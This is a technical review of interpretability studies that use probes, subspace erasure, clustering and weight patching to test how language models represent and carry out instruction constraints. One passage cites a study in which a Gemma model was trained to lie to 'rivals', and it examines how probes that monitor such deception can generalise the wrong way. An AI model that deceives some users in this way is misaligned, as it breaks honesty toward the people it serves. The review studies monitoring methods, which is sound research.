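The general probes scored below the average specialist in all three models, and Rocchetti and Ferrara take this as evidence of limited sharing. But a general probe can score below the average specialist even when constraints share a large core, as the earlier example with nine constraints showed. The same formulas give the accuracy we would expect from the general probe if the nine tasks had nothing in common.

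| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, average accuracy | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| General probe, accuracy | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| General probe if nothing is shared, tasks equally easy | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| General probe if nothing is shared, three easy tasks and six hard ones | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The fourth row assumes that specialists score 0.95 on three tasks and have the same lower score on each of the other six, with the average unchanged. Differences in difficulty between tasks help a general probe because it can concentrate on the easy ones.

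The general probe scores above the more generous of the two no-sharing estimates by 0.10 in Llama and 0.06 in Gemma. Qwen's margin of 0.02 is too small to count as evidence of sharing. If the tasks are equally easy and each signal is the sum of a common part and a specific part, the common part is about 64 percent of the signal's squared length in Llama, 42 percent in Gemma and 28 percent in Qwen. These percentages are rough because they come from rounded averages and assume linear probes with equal noise in every direction. A nonlinear general probe could also recognise the task first and then apply a separate rule to each, and so score well without any shared direction. Still, the gap between general and specialist probes is better evidence for a shared core in Llama than against one.

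The topic results also fit poorly with separate representations. In all three models, the general probe scored higher overall than the topic specialist did on its own task. Label noise may be part of the reason. A news story about the takeover of a software company could answer a request for business news or for technology news, but the swap counts it as a failure for one of them.

### Transfer between tasks and the order of layers

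Each specialist probe was also tested on the other eight tasks. Transfer was weak for most pairs, and stronger transfer tended to occur between tasks that need similar skills. Llama's topic probe was an exception, with accuracies of 0.78 to 0.87 on sentiment and term exclusion. It apparently did better on those two tasks, which it had not been trained on, than on topic, where it scored below the general probe's 0.72.

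This is possible if the three tasks share a direction along which the signal for topic is weak and the signals for the other two are strong. Staying on a subject and avoiding a word have little in common, so it is hard to see which skill the tasks would share. The direction might instead carry a signal that the text is an unlikely continuation of the prompt. Because a model learns to predict text, its activations should reflect the mismatch when a request for sports news is followed by a paragraph about bond prices. Such a signal could respond to many kinds of mismatch.

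Probes could read the structural constraints from early layers but the semantic ones only from later layers. A general probe uses one layer for all tasks, and that layer suits some tasks better than others, while each specialist probe uses the best layer for its own task. This lowers the general probe's score for a reason unrelated to whether the tasks share a representation.

Probes detect structural constraints in early layers, which suggests that they measure text already written rather than a plan for what comes next. Zhang and colleagues could read the length of a finished answer at its last token from as early as layer 2, but they could forecast length at the first token only from about layer 10. Dong and colleagues also found that forecasts of length were weak in early layers and best in the middle ones.

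### Comparison with open-ended text

Rocchetti and Ferrara also compared the constraint signals with activations on open-ended text, to see how much of each signal belongs to ordinary language processing. Llama's signals were more specific to constraints, while Qwen's were mixed with general language features. The signals also transferred better between tasks in models where they were more specific. Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest in their preprint that larger models separate the skills they need for constraints more cleanly, and explicitly reject the idea that larger models develop a more unified signal.

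Comparing three models from three different families can't establish an effect of model size. The comparison is also confounded because the open-ended text was run without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. A signal that appears only with the template may occur in any chat, whether or not it contains a constraint.

Small differences in formatting can change a probe's result. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports that a probe on Mistral 7B scored an AUROC of 0.534, close to guessing, when the pipeline inserted the start-of-text marker twice. Removing the duplicate changed both the score and the choice of layer. Placing open-ended text inside the template, for instance as a reply to "Write something", would make the comparison cleaner.

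### Why accuracy before the answer is at chance

Probe accuracy stayed at chance throughout the prompt, rose sharply when the answer began, remained between about 0.85 and 0.95 during the answer, and peaked at the token that marks its end. From this timing, Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models monitor the constraint as they write and verify it at the end, but do not plan in advance to meet it.

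Their design guarantees the first part of this pattern. A transformer reads from left to right, so the activation $h(x)$ at the last token of a prompt $x$ depends on the prompt alone. The same prompt appears equally often with an answer that matches it and one that does not. If $z = 1$ stands for a match, then

$$P(z = 1 \mid h(x)) = \tfrac12$$

for every prompt, and no probe can do better than 0.5 on average. Imagine a model that settles every word of its answer before writing the first. Its activations would encode the answer it was about to write, but the label describes a text that somebody else supplied, so its accuracy curve would be just as flat. The result therefore does not bear on whether models plan.

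The flat line is also a check on the data. If some options had succeeded more often than others, a probe could have beaten chance by recognising the option in the prompt. Chance accuracy suggests that successes and failures were well balanced across the options.

Heo and colleagues' models answered by greedy decoding, so the prompt determined the whole answer and whether it met the constraint. A probe with full access to what the model does with the prompt could therefore, in principle, have been right every time. If answers are sampled instead, and the model succeeds on prompt $x$ with probability $p(x)$, the probe's accuracy can be at most the average of $\max(p(x), 1 - p(x))$, which is above 0.5 unless $p(x) = 0.5$ for every prompt.

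| | Supplied answers (Rocchetti and Ferrara) | Model's own answers (Heo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical failure | A good answer to a different request | The model's own mistake |
| Best possible score before the answer | 0.5 | 1 |
| Measured score before the answer | Chance | AUROC 0.74 to 0.88 |
| Measured score during the answer | Accuracy about 0.85 to 0.95 | AUROC 0.54 to 0.58 at the middle token |
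| Measured score at the end | Highest | AUROC 0.72 to 0.86 |

Most of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from their use of different labels. Heo and colleagues asked whether activations predict that the model will follow a constraint, and Rocchetti and Ferrara asked whether activations show that a given text has met one. Activations could do both. The two studies also agree that probes transfer poorly between kinds of constraint.

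A probe on a model's own answers can score well by exploiting uneven success rates, as with the constraint types in IFEval-simple. The balanced design avoids this. Agarwal (2026, *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, then probed the last prompt token to predict which of the five each recipe would leave out. The best probe was 83.8 percent accurate. Always guessing the more common outcome across all ingredients gives 65 percent, but a baseline that uses only how often the model leaves out each ingredient (94 percent for heavy cream, 19 percent for garlic) reaches 77.4 percent. The best probe beats that baseline by 6.4 points, nearly all of it from soy sauce and sugar. Asking the model which ingredients it would use predicted its recipes better than any probe, at 87.8 percent.

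The two studies' results still differ for the middle of the answer, where the supplied-answer probes do well and Heo and colleagues' probes barely beat guessing. The most likely reason is that the studies involve different kinds of failure. A news story on the wrong subject is recognizable from its first sentence, but a CV that ends up missing a required keyword has not yet failed halfway through, because the word could still appear.

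By the same reasoning, a sharp rise at the start of the answer is surprising for some of the nine tasks. Suppose a prompt asks for ten words, and the failures are sentences of any other length from 2 to 21, all equally common. If a sentence is still going after three words, 17 of the 19 wrong lengths remain possible, so a reader who judges by the count alone would be right 53 percent of the time. To do much better, a probe would need other cues, such as the way long sentences tend to begin.

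The accuracies of 0.85 to 0.95 are also well above the specialists' averages of 0.71 to 0.76, so they can't represent the typical task under the same conditions. It would help to plot a separate curve for each task and align the curves on the token at which the answer fulfils the instruction, which Rocchetti and Ferrara's software already records as a "completion index". The aligned curves would show whether the signal comes before or after the evidence. Dong and colleagues did something similar when they used only the tokens before an animal's name to predict which animal a story would introduce.

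Even a test on the models' own answers might find little planning at these sizes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) looked for features that represent a word the model will write later, and found them active in Qwen3 14B but rarely in smaller models.

### Recognising a match and following a constraint

A probe on supplied text shows that a model's activations distinguish texts that match a request from texts that don't. But a model could recognise a sentence of exactly 100 characters without being able to write one.

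Zhang and colleagues have the most direct evidence that a model can learn to recognise length without getting better at producing it. They trained models to count the words in text that the models had generated, and then measured how well they met length targets. The training barely changed the score out of 100, which went from 40.9 to 40.7 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 46.0 to 46.8 for Qwen2.5 3B. But when the researchers then rewarded the models for meeting the targets, those that had practised counting scored 3.93 points higher on average than models trained on the reward alone. So learning to recognise length may help models benefit from later training, even though it does not make them meet length targets by itself.

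*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can learn the wrong property when two labels always agree in its training data. In a simple game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained on those trials to read the bit could be reading the answer instead. The two differ on rival trials, where the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on a Gemma 2 9B model that had learned to lie to rivals, so it ranked nearly every pair of trials backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations.

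In Rocchetti and Ferrara's data, whether a text meets the constraint similarly coincides with whether it belongs with its prompt. The texts that meet the constraint are also the ones expected after the prompt, and the failures come from other requests. A probe could learn either distinction and score the same. The two differ only when the model attempts the instruction and narrowly fails, because that answer belongs with its prompt but breaks the constraint.

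Narrow failures are also the ones that matter for monitoring, because a model that gets the length wrong will often miss by a few characters. The character-count options are at least 20 characters apart, so a probe trained on swapped answers never has to distinguish 97 characters from 100. A probe that can only detect a 140-character answer to a 100-character request would miss these smaller errors.

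In his second experiment, Jayabahu trained a separate probe for each of several versions of the system prompt, with the model unchanged. On one version, a newly trained probe and a probe carried over from another version were both perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials they scored 0.080 and 0.986 respectively. Two probes can therefore fit the training task equally well and generalise in opposite ways. A weak transfer score between, say, JSON and sentiment may partly reflect which of several directions that fit the training task the probe happened to learn.

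"Monitoring" also implies that the model uses the signal to decide what to write next, which probes alone can't show. *Where's the Plan?* notes that the line break could carry information about the rhyme passively, through attention to the rhyme word, and activations over an answer could carry information about the request in the same way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suppressed its planning features where the model had succeeded and strengthened them where it had failed, to test whether performance would fall and rise. It concluded that the features do drive the model's output. The equivalent test for constraints would be to erase the match signal while the model writes and see whether it breaks the constraint more often.

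### Missing controls

The simplest missing control is a probe on the answer without the prompt. If the data are perfectly balanced, it should score 0.5. A higher score would mean that texts labelled as failures differ from those labelled as successes in some general way, for instance if texts that contain a banned "the" are longer than texts that avoid it. The flat curve over the prompt rules out only leaks from the prompt.

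*Represented but misread* (2026) uses a fuller set of baselines for a different question. It compares its probes with classifiers based on short strings of characters or words, with 14 surface statistics such as text length and punctuation, and with a probe on the average of the input embeddings, before any layer has processed them. It also reruns the procedure with shuffled labels. *Why2Speak* (2026), which probes models for a decision to intervene or stay silent, shows why text baselines matter. Its probes beat a simple word-based classifier only modestly before the model had written out its reasoning, but by a wide margin afterwards. For constraints, it would also be useful to compare the probes with the probability that the model assigns to the answer given the prompt. If that probability alone separated successes from failures about as well as the probes, the match signal would reflect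 little more than how unlikely the answer was under the model.

How the examples are split between training and testing also matters. Rocchetti and Ferrara use a standard split of 70, 15 and 15 percent, but the swap reuses each text with several prompts. If the same text is a success in the training set and a failure in the test set, a probe that remembers the text will get the test example wrong. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* measured this effect on paired examples with opposite labels. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 with a random split, well below chance, and 0.56 when both members of each pair were kept on the same side of the split. If something similar happened with the nine tasks, the published accuracies would be too low, by an amount that depends on how many distinct texts each task has.

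No replication or published reply seems to exist so far, and the University of Milan's repository lists Rocchetti and Ferrara's paper as a preprint in its first version. The most informative next experiment would connect the two designs by training a probe on supplied answers and applying it, without retraining, to answers the same model writes itself, including those that narrowly miss the constraint. If the probe still separated success from failure, the signal for recognizing compliance in supplied answers would be the same one that tracks the model's own compliance. If it did not, a probe trained directly on the model's own answers, at the same layer and tokens, would show whether the model has a separate signal for its own mistakes or none that a linear probe can read.

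## Subspace erasure and clustering across three models

Probe accuracy doesn't show whether two tasks rely on the same directions in a model's activations, so Rocchetti and Ferrara compared the rowspaces of their best linear probes, one for each of the nine tasks. They deleted one task's rowspace from another task's activations and measured how much accuracy the second task's probe lost. They also grouped the tasks into a tree for each model, based on how similar the rowspaces were. They conclude that both analyses count against a universal mechanism, because few tasks depend on one another and the tasks form different groups in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B.

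### Erasing one task's directions from another's activations

Rocchetti and Ferrara tested every ordered pair of tasks and measured the damage as a normalised accuracy drop, from 0 for none to 1 for a probe reduced to guessing. Most deletions did little. The exceptions differed between models:

- In Gemma, the topic and word-count probes lost accuracy when the researchers deleted the directions of several other tasks.
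- In Llama, the topic probe depended on the directions for sentiment and term exclusion.
- In Qwen, the register probe depended on a wide range of other tasks.

Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that a task with many dependencies combines several skills. The Llama result has independent support, since Llama's topic probe was also the one that transferred well to sentiment and term exclusion. Because two different tests link these three tasks, the tasks probably share directions in Llama.

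The normalisation magnifies small losses in weak probes, so it may exaggerate some of the other dependencies. Topic had the lowest average accuracy of the nine tasks in both Gemma (0.66) and Llama (0.69). But the erasure test used the best linear probes, which are more accurate than these averages. Exaggeration also can't explain the result in Qwen, where topic was again the weakest task but register had the dependencies.

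Deleting the general probe's directions barely affected most specialists. This result is more informative than the pairwise ones because the general probe's directions should lie closer to any shared core. Llama's average accuracies suggested earlier that about 64 percent of each signal's squared length could be common to all tasks. With a core that size, and on the same assumptions, deleting the general probe's direction should cause a normalised drop of about 0.4 in a specialist with an accuracy of 0.76, and about 0.3 in one with an accuracy of 0.95. If the tasks shared nothing, the drop would be at most 0.05. Rocchetti and Ferrara describe the actual effect as minimal, which counts against a core that large in Llama.

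The erasure result would be stronger evidence if all the probes had used the same layer. For example, if the general probe worked best at layer 20 and the character-count probe at layer 3, deleting the general directions from layer 3 could leave in place a shared signal that lies along other directions there.

### What the erasure test leaves out

The erasure test measures damage to a probe, so it can't show whether the model itself would break a constraint. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, found a wide gap between probes and behaviour in a similar setting. They gave Llama 3.2 3B worked examples of a simple task, such as putting a word in capitals. A classifier identified the task from the activation at the last example with 100 percent accuracy. Replacing that activation with the average from another task never made the model switch tasks, at any of its 28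 layers. Replacing the activations at all the example answers at layer 8 made it switch in 96 percent of trials for the best pair of tasks. Across 56 ordered pairs, the similarity of two tasks' activations correlated only weakly (0.31) with whether the switch worked.

In their limitations section, Rocchetti and Ferrara accept that their ablation is "primarily diagnostic" and propose steering models with the rowspaces as a next step.

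Accuracy can also drop when the deleted directions carry no information about the target constraint. The target probe keeps the cutoff it learned before the deletion, and activations usually have a large mean, part of which the deletion can remove. Suppose a probe with a weight vector of length 1 has an accuracy of 0.92, and activations average 10 units along a deleted direction, measured in units of the noise. If the probe gives that direction a weight of 0.1, the deletion lowers every score by 1. Accuracy falls to 0.83, a normalised drop of 0.22, even if the direction is unrelated to the constraint. Centring the activations or refitting the cutoff would prevent this, but the paper mentions neither.

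The test also has no baseline of random deletions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) shows how much such a baseline can matter. It repeats experiments from *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which deletes a grammatical property from the language model BERT and measures the damage to its word predictions. BERT's accuracy was 94.1 percent before any deletion. The table shows its accuracy, in percent, after iterative null-space projection and after mean projection, which deletes one direction for each class, alongside its accuracy after deleting the same number of random directions as each method.

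| Property deleted | Iterative projection | Random, same number | Mean projection | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependencies | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Fine-grained parts of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

For the first two properties, random deletion did more damage than iterative projection, so the damage can't be attributed to losing grammatical information. It came from the number of directions removed, which for syntactic dependencies was 779 with iterative projection and 41 with mean projection. Rocchetti and Ferrara's procedure should need far fewer rounds because a constraint has only two classes, success and failure. However, they do not report how many rounds it used, and Qwen's activations have only 896 dimensions. One random deletion would not be a sufficient control, since *Interventional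 Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that results varied so much between random draws that a single one could mislead.

Rowspaces of unequal size could also explain the asymmetry that Rocchetti and Ferrara report, without any one-way dependence between the skills.

Sharma and colleagues ruled out this explanation in their study of refusal by giving every category of request a two-dimensional subspace at the same layer. They deleted subspaces while the model ran and measured the change in its preference for refusing over complying. The effects were still asymmetric. In Gemma 2 9B, deleting the subspace for deceptive requests strongly changed the model's decisions about harmful and sexual requests, but deleting the subspaces for those requests had little effect on its decisions about deceptive ones. Subspaces closer to the directions that track the decision itself tended to have larger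 effects on other categories. Asymmetry between constraints could therefore be real, but finding its source would require measuring the model's output.

### How the trees are built

Canonical correlation analysis compares two sets of measurements of the same examples. It finds the combination of measurements from each set that makes the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible. Rocchetti and Ferrara use a weighted version from Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. The procedure has six steps.

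1. **Pool the activations.** Each task contributes its test examples, read at the layer and token positions where its best linear probe worked. Stacked together, they form a matrix $X$ with one row for each example.
2. **Project the pool onto each rowspace.** For task $i$, this gives a view $V_i = XP_i$, where $P_i$ is the projection onto the task's rowspace. The view keeps only the part of each activation that lies in the rowspace.
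3. **Correlate two views.** Find the combination of columns in $V_i$ and the combination in $V_j$ with the highest correlation across examples, $\rho_1$. Then find the next pair of combinations, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continue until the smaller rowspace runs out of dimensions.
4. **Average the correlations.** The similarity is $\sum_m \alpha_m \rho_m$, where the weight $\alpha_m$ reflects how much of the view the $m$-th combination accounts for, and the weights add up to 1.
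5. **Turn similarity into distance.** The distance between two tasks is 1 minus their similarity.
6. **Merge the tasks.** Every task starts as its own group. Ward's method repeatedly joins the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups, until one group remains.

Morcos and colleagues added the weights because a plain average counts every direction equally, including those that hold only noise. For example, if two views have correlations of 0.9 and 0.1, and the strongly correlated combination accounts for four fifths of the view, the weighted average is 0.74 and the plain average is 0.5.

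In step 6, the cost of merging groups $A$ and $B$ is

$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

where $|A|$ is the number of tasks in $A$ and $\mu_A$ is the group's centre. The formula treats tasks as points in space, and distances computed as 1 minus a similarity need not fit any such arrangement. Ward's method also always returns a tree, even for random distances, so the existence of groups is not evidence that the tasks have any structure.

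### The groups in Gemma, Llama and Qwen

| Model | Groups |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Term inclusion, term exclusion, topic, toxicity |
| | Character count, word count, JSON, register, sentiment |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Character count alone |
| | Register, JSON, term inclusion, topic |
| | Toxicity, term exclusion, sentiment, word count |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Term exclusion, toxicity |
| | Register, topic |
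| | Term inclusion, sentiment |
| | Character count, word count, JSON |

No two tasks were very close in any model, which Rocchetti and Ferrara take as a sign that each constraint relies on a largely distinct subspace. They also report that some groupings recur across models, including the structural tasks and the pair of term exclusion and toxicity, which they call "negative filtering". They infer that the models share the same basic kinds of skill but combine them differently.

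Of the 36 possible pairs of tasks, only term exclusion and toxicity share a group in all three models. The trees put 16 pairs together in Gemma, 12 in Llama and 6 in Qwen. If the groupings were unrelated, the expected number of pairs together in all three would be

$$36 \times \tfrac{16}{36} \times \tfrac{12}{36} \times \tfrac{6}{36} \approx 0.9$$

One recurring pair is therefore about what chance would produce.

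The three structural tasks (character count, word count and JSON) fall into three different groups in Llama but share a group in Gemma and in Qwen. If tasks were assigned at random to groups of the same sizes, three tasks chosen in advance would end up together one time in 6 in Gemma and one time in 84 in Qwen. Qwen's structural group is the best evidence in the trees for a shared skill.

If the trees reflect skills, term inclusion and term exclusion should be neighbours. Both require checking whether a term appears, though the answer that satisfies one violates the other, so a probe that relied on this check would use the same axis for both. But the two tasks share a group only in Gemma. The probes probably relied on different cues, since a single check should work equally well for both tasks, yet average accuracy in Qwen was 0.83 for exclusion and 0.68 for inclusion.

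On Llama, the tree also disagrees with the transfer and erasure tests. Both tests linked topic to sentiment and term exclusion, but the tree puts topic in a different group from the other two tasks. At least one of the three methods is therefore measuring something other than shared skills.

### Why similar views need not mean similar subspaces

The similarity score compares two projections of the same activations, so it depends on how the activations vary as well as on the rowspaces. For one-dimensional rowspaces with directions $w_i$ and $w_j$, the score is

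$$\rho = \frac{|w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_j|}{\sqrt{(w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_i)(w_j^\top \Sigma\, w_j)}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the pooled activations. The score equals the absolute cosine of the angle between the directions if activations vary equally in every direction. They don't, and in many models one direction has most of the variance. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of any other, and two probes of length 1 each have a component of 0.3 along it and are otherwise orthogonal. The cosine between the probes is 0.09, but the correlation between the views is 0.91. Exactly orthogonal probes can also give correlated views, if the activations along one tend to be high whenever those along the other are. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves the general point that whether two directions are orthogonal does not settle whether the signals along them are statistically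 independent.

Rocchetti and Ferrara treat a similarity of 0 as orthogonal subspaces and 1 as identical ones. Both readings fail when the activations vary unevenly.

An obvious baseline would not fix this. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that many similarity scores are above zero for unrelated data, and proposed shuffling the examples in one of the two datasets to measure the chance level. For canonical correlation, that level is easy to estimate. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, write the mean squared canonical correlation as

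$$\frac{\lVert Q_i^\top Q_j \rVert_F^2}{k}$$

where $k$ is the dimension of the views and the columns of $Q_i$ are an orthonormal basis for the columns of view $i$. This is the overlap score again, except that the space has one dimension for each example instead of one for each number in an activation. With $n$ examples, the chance level is about $k/n$, which is 0.004 for 20-dimensional rowspaces and 5,000 examples.

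Almost any pair of tasks would beat that baseline, because both views come from the same activations and shuffling breaks that link. A fairer baseline projects the same activations onto random subspaces. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* projected the same activations onto a probe's subspace and onto a random one, then compared the results. It found a similarity of up to about 0.2 on centred kernel alignment, which scores how alike the relations between examples are in two datasets, even though random subspaces of this kind are nearly orthogonal.

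Another problem is that the pool mixes activations from different layers and token positions. Activations from layers 3 and 20 usually differ more than activations from successes and failures within one layer. If two rowspaces each capture part of this layer difference, their views will be correlated regardless of what the rowspaces encode about constraints.

These problems mostly raise the similarities, yet the tasks came out far apart, which favours the conclusion that the rowspaces are distinct. Noise lowers the similarities, though, because two estimates of the same subspace from limited data may not resemble each other. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) measured this effect in activations from answers that agreed with a user's false claim and answers that agreed with a true one. The two groups' ten-dimensional subspaces had an overlap score of 0.153. The study also pooled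 all 203 activations and split them at random 500 times into groups of the original sizes. The average overlap was only 0.317, so two groups that did not differ would be expected to score about 0.317, not 1. A distance of 0.7 between two constraints could mean that they share everything or very little, depending on the distance between two estimates of the same constraint's rowspace.

Noise matters even more for the shape of the trees, because when every distance is large, small differences decide which tasks merge first. If term exclusion were 0.80 from toxicity and 0.82 from topic, an error of 0.03 could change which of the two it merges with. Rocchetti and Ferrara trained their probes three times with different random seeds, so they could have checked whether Llama's tree stayed the same across runs, but they show only one tree for each model.

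The choice of similarity score also affects the result. Morcos and colleagues note that their weighted measure is not symmetric, since the weights come from only one of the two views. Ward's method needs a single distance for each pair, and Rocchetti and Ferrara don't say how they chose it. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, found none that did well on every test. On BERT, the weighted measure ranked layers perfectly by how far apart they were, but it scored only 0.27 to 0.35 out of 1 at separating groups of models trained differently.

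### The reply about layers

Rocchetti and Ferrara discuss one of these objections, the comparison across layers, at length. They point to the additive residual stream, and they also argue that null-space projection finds the main directions of variance, which are more stable than finer features. This second argument is weak, because a probe's weights point in the direction where successes and failures differ, and activations may vary very little in that direction.

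Their empirical reply is that the trees group related tasks across distant layers. The structural group in Qwen and Gemma supports this, but in Llama the same tasks split into three groups, which counts against it.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) computed directions for agreeing with a user's true claims and for agreeing with false ones. The two directions had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10 but only 0.07 by layer 25, and they moved somewhat closer again after layer 30. Whether a study reported one shared representation or two separate ones would therefore have depended on whether it used layer 8 or layer 25. Feucht and colleagues saw the opposite trend in Llama 3.1 8B, where the subspaces for the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours became more alike around layers 16 to 20, well above the overlap of 1,000 pairs of random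 subspaces.

### Size, training and architecture

Rocchetti and Ferrara attribute the differences between the trees to architecture. But their models also differ in training data, activation width and size (Llama has 16 times as many parameters as Qwen). A 0.5-billion-parameter Llama might have the same tree as Qwen, and two training runs of the same Llama might produce different trees.

A better design compares several sizes within one family and similar sizes across families. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) did this in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, using three sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. For ten tasks, they compared the connections each task uses between model components, rather than subspaces. In all five models, arithmetic tasks resembled one another more than they resembled grammatical ones. The finer groupings agreed only moderately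 between models, with no simple pattern by family or size. If constraints behave the same way, a broad distinction, such as counting versus tone, may recur in every model, while the similarity between particular constraints, such as term exclusion and toxicity, may depend on the model.

### Comparisons with stronger baselines

Studies of other behaviours since 2025 include many of the missing checks. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared agreement with true claims, agreement with false claims, and flattery. They built each behaviour's direction from nine datasets, included a baseline with random labels, and found the same geometry in five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. When they steered the models' writing along one behaviour's direction, mainly that behaviour changed, even after they removed the other behaviours' directions. The steering results are much stronger evidence for separate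 representations than a tree of probe subspaces.

Sharma and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about categories of refusal. They used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and resampled their data to check that the subspaces were stable. In Llama 3 8B, deleting another category's subspace changed the model's preference for refusing by 3.71 on average, nearly as much as deleting the category's own subspace (4.06). Overlap correlated only weakly with the size of these effects, at about 0.35 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.21 in Gemma 3 27B, and Mistral Small 24B showed a different pattern. Overlap between two constraints would therefore be a poor guide to whether changing one changes the other.

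Low overlap can also be misleading, because two directions that barely overlap may still affect each other. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that deleting one of two orthogonal refusal directions from a running model still changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. The paper proposes a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if deleting either one leaves the other's strength unchanged throughout the model.

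*What, Where, and How (2026)* used a better test for such trees. It clustered programming concepts by the neurons they activate and compared each candidate group with 10,000 random groups of the same size. For a group of type-system concepts in Rust, the average overlap was 0.535, compared with 0.112 for random groups. Nine tasks allow only 84 groups of three and 36 pairs, so the lowest p-value a single pair can reach is 1 in 36. A study of constraints would need more tasks before a single pairing could be convincing.

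*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods (2026)* compares whole trees built for methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data. It records the height at which each pair of items first joins in each tree, then correlates these heights between trees. This cophenetic correlation would measure how far the trees of Gemma, Llama and Qwen agree without anyone having to pick out matching pairs.

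A firmer comparison of constraints would analyze all the tasks at the same layer and repeat this for every layer. It would delete equal numbers of directions and compare the resulting drops with those from many random deletions. It would estimate each task's rowspace separately on two halves of the data, so that the distance between two tasks could be compared with the distance between two estimates for the same task. It would also delete one constraint's directions while the model writes and check how often the model still meets the others. No published study of several constraints seems to have done all of this.

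## The attention heads and neurons that carry out constraints

Probes and subspaces describe the information in a model's activations, but not which parts of the model produce or use it. To check whether a model uses the same parts to follow two constraints, researchers can copy, replace or switch off single attention heads and neurons.

An attention head determines how much each token takes from the tokens before it. It multiplies the activation $h_i$ of the current token by one weight matrix to get a query $q_i$, and the activation of every token up to that point by another to get a key $k_j$. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight $a_{ij}$ on that token:

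$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V h_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and the directions along which it writes. If a head's query at a token in the middle of an answer matches the key of "lowercase" in the prompt, the head can copy information about that request to the token.

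A neuron works on one token at a time. In Llama models it has three sets of weights, $g$, $u$ and $w$, and adds

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g^\top h)\,(u^\top h)\; w$$

to the residual stream. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into roughly zero. So $g$ opens or closes the neuron, $u$ helps set its strength, and $w$ is the direction it writes. Llama 3.2 3B, the model with the most detailed results on constraints, has 672 heads and 229,376 neurons.

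### Copying weights from a tuned model into its base

Sun and colleagues compare an instruction-tuned model with its base model on the same prompt, which contains a constraint. They copy the weights of one head or neuron from the tuned model into the base model and check whether the base model's activations become more like those of a model that has registered the constraint.

To judge this, they compute an instruction vector for each constraint, as Stolfo and colleagues did, and measure the similarity $F$ between that vector and the activation at one chosen layer, layer 17 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B. The score of a component $c$ is the average over prompts of

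$$\frac{F(\text{base with } c\text{'s tuned weights}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}$$

For example, if the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.8 in the tuned model and 0.26 after the copy, the component restores 10 percent of the difference.

Activation patching, the usual alternative to Weight Patching, copies a component's output instead of its weights. Suppose an early neuron detects a request for capitals and a middle-layer head passes the signal on. Copying the head's output from the tuned model into the base model also copies the signal, so the head looks important. Copying the head's weights does not, because the head then works on the base model's activations, which lack the signal. Weight Patching therefore tends to identify components that create the signal, while activation patching also identifies those that relay it.

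Testing every neuron this way took about 25 hours for the 3B model and 20 days for a 13B model on three graphics cards, so Sun and colleagues rank neurons with a gradient-based approximation that takes seconds. The approximate and exact lists of the top 1,000 neurons shared 80 percent of their neurons in the 3B model, but only 49 percent in the 13B model.

The study covers six IFEval constraints: all capitals, no commas, a title, several marked sections, a number of highlighted sections, and quotation marks around the answer. Sun and colleagues dropped the other constraints because their vectors were too weak to measure recovery reliably. The results therefore don't cover word limits, required keywords or the language of the answer. A single direction captures each of the six constraints well, so they may resemble one another more than constraints do in general.

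### Early neurons, middle heads and late neurons

The analysis of the capitals constraint suggests three stages. The table shows the effects of switching off the highest-ranked components of each stage and of restoring them in the base model.

| Stage | Components | Switched off | Restored in the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the signal | Neurons in early layers | Compliance collapses abruptly once enough are gone | Strong recovery |
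| Reading and routing it | Heads in middle layers | A few are enough to cause a sharp loss | Limited recovery |
| Turning it into output | Neurons in late layers | Compliance falls quickly, with effects that roughly add up | Substantial recovery |

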